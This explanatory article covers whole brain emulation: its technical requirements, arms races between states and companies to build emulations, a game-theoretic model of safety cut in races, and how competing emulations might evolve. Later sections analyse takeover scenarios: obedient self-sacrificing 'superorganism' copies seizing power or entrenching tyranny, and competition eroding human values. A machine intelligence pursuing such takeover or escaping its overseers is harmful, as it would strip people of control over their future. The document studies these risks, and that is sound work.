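# Arms races to build brain emulations, and whether emulations before AI would raise total existential risk

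## What brain emulation is and why its order relative to AI matters

A brain emulation, also called a whole brain emulation, upload or "em", is a computer program that reproduces the working of one particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. People who study catastrophic risk are interested in emulations because they offer a route to machines that do human intellectual work, separate from the one AI companies are following, and because the order in which emulations and AI arrive might change humanity's chances of survival. Some of these people want emulations to come first, some think that would make matters worse, and others think AI will arrive first whatever anyone prefers.

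*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that later writers call the Roadmap, is the usual technical starting point. It distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also matches the internal causes that produce them. In the report's notation, a system with state x(t) and inputs I moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the original only if F is the same rule as f once the states of one system are translated into those of the other.

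Taken strictly, this requirement would probably rule out emulating brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Brains work despite that noise, so such a model would do something the original might well have done.

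An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original brain, both over seconds of activity and over months of learning. A crude emulation might reproduce only the sleeping and waking rhythms of a generic brain. A better one would have the full human range of behaviour and learning without resembling any particular person, and a still better one would keep most of one person's memories and skills. The risk arguments mostly concern whether an emulation can do a job, which it might manage even if it lacked much of what made up the original person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, allows for emulations that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects. Because these arguments depend on what emulations do, they hold equally well whether or not an emulation is conscious or is the same person as the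 original.

### What an emulation needs

Brain emulation needs a scan of the brain's structure, models of how neurons behave and change, and a computer that can simulate the brain together with a body and surroundings.

The scan has to be fine enough to trace the thinnest nerve fibres and find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Experts at the 2007 workshop behind the Roadmap mostly settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, though only in an informal poll. The established way to see such detail is to fix a dead brain chemically, slice it and image the slices with an electron microscope, which destroys the brain. After much processing, the images yield a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain or region and the connections between them. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* how researchers made the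 first complete connectome of a fruit fly. They stained the tissue with heavy metals, sliced and imaged it, and used software to trace the cells. People then spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing.

One can write a connectome as a large matrix in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. This matrix strongly constrains how the brain works but does not fully determine it. Mineault lists what it leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. For example, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but more than twenty years later Sandberg and Bostrom noted that detailed electrical data on those cells were still lacking.

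So someone also has to supply the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and how those responses change. Some changes are quick, as when a synapse that has just fired repeatedly becomes stronger or weaker for a moment. Others take minutes or hours and underlie lasting memory. An emulation with only the rules for quick changes might respond sensibly for a short while but would never learn anything. Sandberg and Bostrom also counted more than 200 known neuromodulators (substances that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave), with others still to find. They thought an emulation would probably have to include all the interactions of these neuromodulators, since they affect mood, learning and perception.

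Sandberg and Bostrom say that brain emulation is infeasible unless the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old games console by tracking its bits and ignoring the electrons. By contrast, nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without following the small eddies too. Most of the workshop's experts guessed that the right level for modelling brains lies somewhere between individual neurons firing and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

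The computer then has to store all this and update it fast enough to be useful. The emulated brain also needs a body to sense and move with, either a simulated one in a virtual world or a robot. People deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within a few days, and an emulated person presumably would too. Some learned control of movement sits in the spinal cord, so an emulation made from the brain alone and attached to a generic cord might spend what felt like months relearning how to move. But these problems need not stop the emulation from working. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) thought that very crude fingers, eyes and ears would be enough for an upload to write novels or do mathematics.

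### Copying a brain without understanding it

The case for brain emulation rests on the claim that people could build a working brain without first understanding how brains produce intelligence. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, they would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules that determine how each part changes from one moment to the next. If the parts and rules are right, the behaviour of the whole follows, including behaviour that the builders cannot explain. Hanson compares emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without knowing how the program does its job.

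Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the claim has limits. Builders need some theory to decide which data matter, and some grasp of higher-level function to tell whether a test has succeeded. In practice, the work would involve a broad understanding of many low-level mechanisms, but that understanding would still fall far short of a theory of the mind.

Emulation research is useful for other things even before it is finished. Along the way, researchers would build partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or mechanism of the brain that fall short of a whole person. They might also discover how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns, and use the same method in a machine of their own design. The result would be neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing anyone's brain and need not have human memories or attachments. De novo AI is the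 broader category of AI that people design or train instead of copying from a brain, and it includes today's language models. Neuromorphic AI sits awkwardly between de novo AI and emulation, and several of the people who worry about emulation research worry mainly that it could lead to neuromorphic AI instead.

### Why an emulation is not just another skilled worker

An emulated engineer might seem no more remarkable in a single conversation than the original, but her employer could copy her and run her faster. Suppose that her training took twenty-five years of school, university and work, and that a company now holds her emulation as a file. With enough hardware, the company can copy the file a thousand times in an afternoon and have a thousand engineers with the same twenty-five years behind them. Hanson points out that such copies need no upbringing or training and are ready to work at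 once. If the hardware can also run each copy at ten times human speed, together they do 10,000 engineer-weeks of work in one calendar week, or roughly 190 years of one person's labour.

The company can also pause a copy halfway through a task and resume it a month later. It can save her one morning when she is rested and well briefed, run her until she tires, and then go back to the saved version. It can store versions indefinitely or send one to another continent over a data link. None of this has ever been possible with human workers. Most of the hopes and fears about emulations come from these few operations, and few depend on exceptional intelligence.

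Copying emulations and speeding them up both have limits. A thousand copies of one engineer would share her blind spots, and Hanson expected large families of copies to do worse in trades that reward variety of thought. The distance between computers limits speed. Signals take at least about a millisecond to cross a human brain, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the computers running one emulation at normal speed should be within 300 kilometres of each other, the distance light travels in that time. At ten times normal speed, the limit drops to 30 kilometres. If computing power is scarce when emulation arrives, early emulations may well run slower than people.

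How scarce computing power will be when human emulations arrive depends on which of the necessary technologies matures last. If computing power does, researchers will emulate insects, then mice, then larger mammals as machines improve, and everyone will see human emulations coming. If scanning or neuron modelling matures last, there may already be a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than the new software needs, so that many fast copies can run at once. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a late breakthrough in scanning or modelling could take the field from simple animals to humans quickly, on relatively small computers, leaving society little time to think about it.

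If the thousand engineers worked on better chips or emulation software, their results would make the next batch of copies faster and cheaper, and that batch would improve the machines again. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability that occurs when machines do the work of improving machines. A large population of emulated researchers could start one, although writers on AI usually picture a single program rewriting itself. A transition is the longer period in which a new kind of machine intelligence goes from first working example to dominant influence. It might contain an explosion or be quite gradual. A transition is "emulation-first" or "AI-first" depending on which kind of machine first reaches human-level ability across most work.

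### The question and its history

In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen if uploads came before human-level AI, and dealt mostly with wages and population. The Roadmap covered the engineering in 2008 and deliberately left out the social consequences. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers around the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, discussed in papers and workshops whether uploads or AI should come first. Many hoped for uploads first but feared that the research would produce neuromorphic AI along the way. Bostrom set out the arguments on both sides in *Superintelligence* (2014). The dispute revived in 2026, when AI was already far ahead. That March the head of a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly". Outside neuroscientists found the published evidence for this too thin, according to Phonandroid's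 *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). In September Mineault denied that anyone had uploaded a fly.

This history has led to two claims about existential risk, the probability of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One is about arms races to build brain emulations, and the other is about whether emulations arrive before AI.

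According to the racing argument, companies or states would compete to build emulations because the first to succeed would gain a workforce it could copy at will. Under that pressure, they would use emulations before anyone had properly tested them or secured the computers that hold them.

The order may matter because, if emulations came first, humanity would have to survive their arrival and later the arrival of a more capable de novo AI. Each transition carries a chance of catastrophe, and the two together might be more dangerous than AI alone.

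People who want emulations before AI argue that an emulation starts out with human motives, and that its makers have long experience of how human minds behave. Emulated researchers might also work out how to control AI before anyone builds an AI that needs controlling. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue in which Sandberg took part, opens with a version of this idea, which is to emulate the people who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and run them faster. Opponents reply that human motives are often poor and might not be preserved in an emulation, and that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before any faithful emulation did. A slower, emulation-led transition leaves more time to respond, but a possible disadvantage is that it makes a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several powers hold advanced machine intelligence and none controls the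 rest. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading-group notes, reports Bostrom's view that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that the balance is unclear once a second transition is included.

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that working towards emulation looks extremely valuable to someone who is pessimistic about other forms of AI and thinks the research makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. The second condition has become much harder to believe since 2014, and many people who accept all the other arguments for emulations now reject the project because of timing alone.

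## Why rivals might race to build emulations, and what a race would make them skip

The main reason to expect a race is that emulations could quickly relieve shortages of first-rate people. Laboratories, armies and software companies all have such shortages, and spending more money relieves them slowly. A government that wants twice as many good missile designers has to recruit talented young people and train them for years. With a working emulation of one designer, it would only need more computers to run copies. The same reasoning applies equally to scientists, officers and programmers.

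A state with a six-month lead could run a thousand copies of a leading weapons scientist at ordinary human speed. By the time its rival started its first copy, the leader would have 500 years of that scientist's work. Much of this would be wasted, because the copies would duplicate each other's ideas and physical experiments would take as long as before. But even a tenth of it would be longer than most careers. The lead could also grow if some of the copies worked on making emulations cheaper to run. Companies would face similar pressure. A firm that could copy its best programmer cheaply would undercut competitors that pay salaries, and those competitors would need their own emulations to stay in business.

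Fear would push states the same way. A state might buy more computers to run more copies of its best security programmer, wanting only to protect its emulation files from theft. Its rival would see a growing team of experts in breaking into such systems, and could not check what they were working on. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to defend itself look to the other like preparations for attack. The dilemma could be unusually severe with emulations because striking first might work so well. An intruder that got into the right computers could erase a rival's whole emulated workforce without damaging the machines, and then run its own copies on them. If the copies also thought faster than people, human leaders would have little time to find out what the other side was doing, let alone negotiate.

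A state that expected a rival's project to be decisive would have reason to spy on it, sabotage it or bomb it before it was finished. So a race could lead to war before anyone had an emulation, unless the other powers did not know about the project, did not understand what it could do, or thought they could still win the race.

### Motives and treaties

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote an early paper on these problems, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He treats designed AI and emulations together, as two kinds of software that might match skilled humans and then design their own successors. Several writers had called for regulation to slow that process and give people time to make the machines safe. Others had replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some cited failures to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman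 examines how far the nuclear comparison holds and what sets intelligent software apart from nuclear weapons.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, cites Shulman's paper in arguing that private developers will find it harder to work in secret as government surveillance improves. It also expects governments to dominate eventually, and points to the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) as evidence of what the American government can do when it tries hard. A government might therefore take over a company's project if the company seemed close to building a human emulation.

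Shulman and Armstrong examine motives further in a 2011 abstract on arms races and intelligence explosions. They write about AI, not emulations specifically, but most of their reasoning applies to both. In their view, the main prize is faster technological development. They doubt it is automated weapons, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A state with sole use of advanced AI for a few months could start an intelligence explosion in that time and end up many generations of technology ahead. That lead would be much more likely than a one-generation lead to let it safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

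Head starts of the necessary length are fairly common. The first five nuclear powers, for example, first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong add that the second and third had help, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it.

All this depends on emulated researchers speeding up research. A thousand emulated officers commanding today's equipment would be more like the drones, useful but not enough to overturn the balance of power. Even a large technological lead might not be enough. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank IAPS, gives reasons to doubt that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, could soon overcome nuclear deterrence. States can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile mechanically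 would probably leave dozens of warheads working. Copies of human scientists would presumably find overcoming nuclear deterrence harder still. But states race because of what they fear a rival might achieve, and a government could easily have that fear even if it were unfounded.

The risk of accidents is another difference from the nuclear case. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely, and a more formal analysis came only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong say one can learn little from the episode about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe, because the danger turned out not to be real. They think the danger from AI development is real. An accident would threaten all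 of humanity, while whoever developed AI first would keep most of the benefit. The powers with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk would also be most likely to take the lead.

Shulman and Armstrong conclude that states have more to gain from controlling AI by treaty than from controlling nuclear weapons, but will find it harder to do. Most countries can tolerate a new nuclear power because deterrence has held and allies offer protection, whereas a successful intelligence explosion anywhere could put every other state at risk. AI also brings large ordinary benefits, so they think a ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They find agreements that slow the race, require safety measures and share the benefits among all the powers more promising.

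Such an agreement would still need inspectors. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and large specialised equipment that nuclear weapons need, so inspectors would have to monitor people and computers throughout a country. A government that cheated successfully might also become too strong for anyone to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that early AI systems might help, because a power that gained a decisive advantage from them could then enforce safety rules on everyone, though few governments would find that reassuring unless they expected to be that power.

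Emulations would pose some of the same policing problems as nuclear weapons, but in a worse form. Copies of the same emulated engineer could design bridges or missiles, so inspectors could not tell civilian from military use without looking at what each copy was doing, which would expose commercial and military secrets. The first scan of a human brain, however, would be much harder to hide than a team of programmers, because completing it in a year could take something like 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand laboratory workers. A treaty might therefore be fairly easy to verify until someone completed that scan, and much harder afterwards, when the file could be copied to any country with enough computers.

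Arms control has a mixed record. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states resist limits on weapons that are effective or give a decisive battlefield advantage, even very harmful ones, but they weigh that value against how horrible the weapon seems. By this measure, emulations are poor candidates for arms control, because emulated engineers would be very useful and would not seem horrible.

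Small disagreements about inspection can also matter. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The two sides had other differences, and that year they settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and test bans. It is fairly hopeful about AI, arguing that with preparation, states could reduce verification problems to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, is less hopeful, calling traditional arms control ill-suited to general-purpose AI. Neither work is about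 emulations, but the need for so many microscopes is some reason to think the more hopeful view fits emulation better than AI, at least in the early stages.

### A mathematical model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small model of how competition between teams affects safety. They designed it for AI but say it can apply to other technological races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

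In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, its skill at building the technology, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

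Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, teams usually differ too much in capability for a weaker one to catch up by dropping precautions.

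Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team leads by 0.2, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to avoid being overtaken.

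The teams stop cutting safety when the leader reaches 0.4. To win, the second team would then have to go down to 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. If enmity rises to 1, the same lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, although neither team has become worse at its work. The second team adds to the danger by being close behind, even though it doesn't win.

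If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level, s. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose from its own recklessness and takes fewer precautions.

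Armstrong and colleagues also consider a case in which each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

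Surprisingly, complete ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on enmity. In this table, at an enmity of 0.5, the teams are safer if they all know everything than if each knows only about itself. At an enmity of 1, the two conditions are equally safe. Private knowledge becomes slightly safer at that enmity when μ is larger.

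More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend persuading teams to merge. They also suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

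Parts of the model fit emulation well. If a short lead could become a military or economic one, finishing first would bring a large advantage, and enmity between hostile states would be high. Rivals would probably also know a lot about each other's progress, because projects would emulate worms, flies and mice on the way to humans and might well announce these steps. That puts emulation nearer the last column of the table, which is as bad for enemies as any other column.

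The assumption that a failure would be a disaster for everyone fits emulation less well. A botched emulation might be only a confused or distressed person in a computer, which would be terrible for that person and a setback for the project, but no threat to anyone else. If failure harms only the team that fails, the second team can wait to see whether the leader fails. The model would then overestimate the pressure to skip precautions. The model is more realistic if people give unreliable emulations control of weapons or important research, or if someone steals the files.

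Some precautions also probably don't slow a team down. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, one reader objected that teams will want some kinds of safety because their systems won't work in the real world without them. This objection is stronger for emulation than for AI, because a team that never checks whether its emulated engineer can think may end up with an emulation that can't do engineering. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring technologies in which recklessness gains little, and emulation might partly qualify. Teams in a race are most likely to skip the precautions whose absence causes no visible problems in the first few weeks.

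### What a hurried project would leave out

Teams in a race might well skip animal testing. Because scanning destroys the brain, a team that later discovers it failed to record some important molecule cannot go back for it. A careful project would therefore emulate at least one complete mouse, preferably several, and perhaps then monkeys, before scanning a human brain. At each stage the team would have to check whether it had collected the right information and whether the emulation behaved like the animal. Even if each round of building, testing and correcting took only two months, which is optimistic, this would add at least several months, which is about the length of lead that Shulman and Armstrong think could be decisive.

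The welfare of emulated test animals matters too. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) says that their moral status is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. A cautious approach is to assume that an emulated mouse could have any mental property that a real mouse has, including pain, and to give it a virtual anaesthetic whenever a real mouse would need one. However, a project that tests more thoroughly for human safety will create more animals that might suffer. A hurried project would save time by running fewer tests, and could save more by taking less care over the tests it did run.

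A race would also discourage long trials of an emulation's learning and personality. A project could correctly model how neurons respond from moment to moment but get the rules for lasting synaptic change slightly wrong.

The result might resemble a person who has taken a drug for a long time. Fast dynamics seem fairly robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The slower changes depend on neurons switching genes on and off and making new proteins, and small disturbances to this more delicate chemistry have noticeable effects. Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. SSRIs, the common antidepressants, alter how people process emotion. Changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects a person's style of thinking. Someone who has taken sedatives for a year can still hold a conversation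 and knows who she is, but she may remember less of that year and react differently to events.

On its first day, the flawed emulation has the synapses it inherited from the scan, so it recognises its friends, remembers its training and solves the problems its makers set. But every experience alters its synapses by slightly the wrong amount, and the errors build up too slowly for an interview in the first week to reveal them. After some months, its memory, moods and judgement may have changed in ways the original person's would not have. It might even drift into a state that no living brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

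Researchers have no easy way to check the rules in advance. They would need to watch particular synapses change over hours or days inside an intact brain, but detailed imaging destroys the tissue, so they can look only once. They can repeatedly measure neurons grown in a dish, but those may not behave as they would in a head. The team would probably have to run the emulation for a long time and watch it. Because a destructive scan would leave no living original, they could compare the emulation only with the memories of people who knew her.

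A project in a race would be tempted to put a thousand copies of an emulation to work after its first good week. All the copies would have the same wrong rules, so their faults might well appear at about the same time in every office that relied on them. A crude remedy would be to delete each copy every few days and start again from the original file. Errors would not have time to accumulate, but the copies would also lose whatever they had learned. Many useful jobs take only a few days, so a hurried project might well accept that loss. This could make early emulations less dangerous than they first appear, as long as projects resisted the temptation to let the most productive copies keep their memories.

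Getting consent also takes time. The first people to undergo a destructive scan would have to agree to die, at least biologically, for an uncertain result. Healthy scientists at the height of their careers would probably be reluctant. A project that wasn't racing could wait for suitable volunteers who were already dying, and make sure they understood the risks. A government that feared losing could pressure people to agree, or settle for someone less suitable.

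The volunteer might have agreed to be scanned without agreeing to have a thousand copies of herself design weapons, or to have most of them deleted at the end of the week. Each copy could reasonably have its own opinion about this, so a project that took consent seriously would ask the copies and accept some refusals. A racing project could instead keep restarting the emulation from the saved scan until a copy agreed. Done often enough, this would select for obedience and might lead to groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

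Finally, a rushed team would be tempted to skip some security work. Anyone who steals an emulation file gets the worker herself, along with every password and secret she remembers. A thief would have less reason than the original team to respect promises made to the volunteer, and might not know about faults the team had found. Protecting the file properly might require special hardware, isolated buildings and slow checks on every piece of software. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that security also matters for open emulation research, which would be safer if computers can be made secure and perhaps more dangerous if they cannot.

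### Reasons to doubt that there would be a race

Emulation research does not look much like an arms race at present, and nobody behaves as though a few months' lead would decide the balance of power. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on it, and its funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Much of the work is open, and anyone can download the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain.

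Emulation research would also bring in little money until the first human emulations worked. An AI company can sell each improved model and spend the money on the next one, but nobody would pay for the labour of an emulated worm or mouse. Even the first human emulations might bring disappointing returns, because they could cost far more per hour than the people they copied. A government that wanted machine scientists quickly would have good reason to fund AI instead.

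Emulated animals would probably give society some warning, as 80,000 Hours notes, but governments and companies would also learn from them when to start racing. An emulated mouse that could learn would be of little use as a worker, but it would be good evidence that emulating a human mostly required money and scale. Investors and defence ministries might then get involved quickly, and researchers might stop sharing their work openly. The present calm is therefore weak evidence about how people would behave in the last few years before success, the period that matters for the racing argument.

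Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) expected a fairly benign outcome. They asked whether brain emulation was plausible by 2063 and identified two main uncertainties: whether engineers would develop tiny probes that could gather data from neurons inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They derived four scenarios from these uncertainties and thought the most likely was one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. This is not a very confident guess, since whether the culture would be cooperative was one of their two main uncertainties.

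*Embracing competitive developments* (Koene 2011) starts from nearly the opposite assumption. Randal Koene, who promotes brain emulation through the organisation Carboncopies, describes a world of "Universal Darwinism", where competition and natural selection operate everywhere and at every scale. He argues that what a thinking being most needs to succeed in such a world is a consistent system of rewards directed towards its own survival. Some beings will learn to modify their own rewards, as he thinks humans have begun to do, and those with no fixed purpose may fall into nihilism. Koene treats competition as part of the case for building emulations, so some of the field's own researchers would probably disagree with an appeal to help prevent a race.

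His premise is little help in predicting how fierce a race would be, however. States have always competed, yet nearly all of them have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* counts among the most effective agreements despite its exceptions and violators. Chemical weapons were easier to give up because they horrified people and seldom won wars, whereas a state that gave up emulations might forgo the best scientists it could ever have.

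## How emulations would compete once they are in use

Even if the race to build emulations ends well, and the first ones are faithful copies of decent people who agreed to everything, the companies and states that run them would still compete. They would decide every day which emulations to copy again and which to delete, and over time the population might become quite unlike the original one. This could happen without any accident or attack, and each decision might look sensible to the person who made it.

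### Copies that accept deletion

Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that superorganisms would be more productive than other emulations and would therefore come to outnumber them. He uses the term for a group of related emulations, typically copies of one person, whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Two copies of an emulated engineer are identical when her employer makes them, but they soon diverge as one spends a month designing a bridge and the other spends it arguing with a manager. Each then has memories of her own that she would lose if she were deleted. Most people in her position would object to being deleted, and an employer gains a great deal from a copy who doesn't.

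Part of the gain comes from restarting the engineer before she tires. Her employer can give every short task to a copy saved when she was working at her best, and delete it afterwards to free the hardware. If a job requires learning, one copy can do the learning and the employer can save that copy as the new starting point. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies.

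Better training could matter more, because its gains accumulate. An owner could teach a million copies of one person in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some of these discoveries would work only on that person's brain, so rivals running emulations of other people could not use them.

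Deletion also makes it easier to trust copies. An owner can put a saved version through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch its software as it runs. The results apply to every copy of that version until experience changes the copy. If copies agree to be deleted after running for a short time, they have no time to develop new loyalties.

Some people would probably accept these terms. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard the deletion of a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even a selfish person who is about to become two copies has some reason to encourage this disposition,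 because if she cares only about her own future selves, she will want the two copies to care about each other.

As long as emulations earn more than their computers cost to rent, someone would profit by making more of them, and competition would push wages down until they roughly equal the rent. At that point even a modest advantage would be decisive. A group that gets 20% more work out of each computer could bid more for computers, raising the rent beyond what emulations who insist on keeping their memories can afford.

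Shulman expects that a country could forbid all this only at a large economic cost. If economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon outgrow and overpower those that did not. It might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. The prospect of that loss would strongly deter ordinary people. A superorganism could replace its lost members on new hardware, and might regard the loss as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day.

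The argument depends on how much work suits short-lived copies. In a comment on a review of his 2016 book, Robin Hanson pointed out that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. Saving a new version after each useful lesson would help, but different copies would learn different things, and nobody knows how to merge the copies into one mind. Superorganisms would therefore probably do best in standardised work, and their advantage in other work might be quite small.

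### Takeover, erosion and trust

Shulman considers two ways emulations could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, both taken from Nick Bostrom. In one, a group with objectionable values takes over the world. In the other, nobody is in control, and competition gradually removes happiness, humour and perhaps conscious experience because minds without them do more work. Superorganisms make a takeover more likely but may make this gradual loss less likely, because many copies with the same stable motives can act together.

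A government could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one well-tested person, and replace each copy before its opinions had time to shift. It could even assign a copy to watch each resident. It could use this power to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a liberal democratic constitution. It could also make a tyranny permanent, because the copies would never disobey, and tyrannies often fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying.

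The same stability could let states verify treaties without giving away secrets. Shulman suggests that rival powers form joint teams from copies of their own trusted emulations, and run each team inside a program whose code everyone can read. All members would see the same evidence, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The operators would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, so that they forgot any military secrets they had seen. The scheme needs very secure computers, but it would protect secrets in a way that human inspection can't, because human inspectors' memories can't be erased.

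If this arrangement covered all the major powers, it could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making authority. Emulations would have good reason to want one, because without it any group that refused a risky alteration might fall behind a group that accepted it, even if the alteration sometimes caused insanity or changed people's values. But by the time emulations set up a singleton, competition might already have given them values that humans would find worthless. Shulman's main practical advice is therefore to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations with great care.

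### Hanson's world of cheap copies

Hanson reached a calmer view from much the same economics. In his 1994 essay, he imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and would make copies of herself as long as each would earn enough to find life worth living. Unless someone stopped them, even a few such lawyers would keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working would be copies of one person.

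*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) extends this to a whole society. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs and there are about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. He told Gizmodo that wages must also cover training, but that all the trained copies share that cost. A $1 million training course would add only $10 per copy if 100,000 copies shared it. Skilled workers would then earn almost no more than unskilled ones, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

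Most of the wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members would typically run at about a thousand times human speed and work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. "Spurs", copies that begin in the morning and end or retire the same day, would do most of the work. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from what they do. He expects emulations to think of a spur's end as something they choose not to remember rather than as death. The people he describes have much of the disposition that Shulman's "superorganisms" need, though Hanson doesn't use that word.

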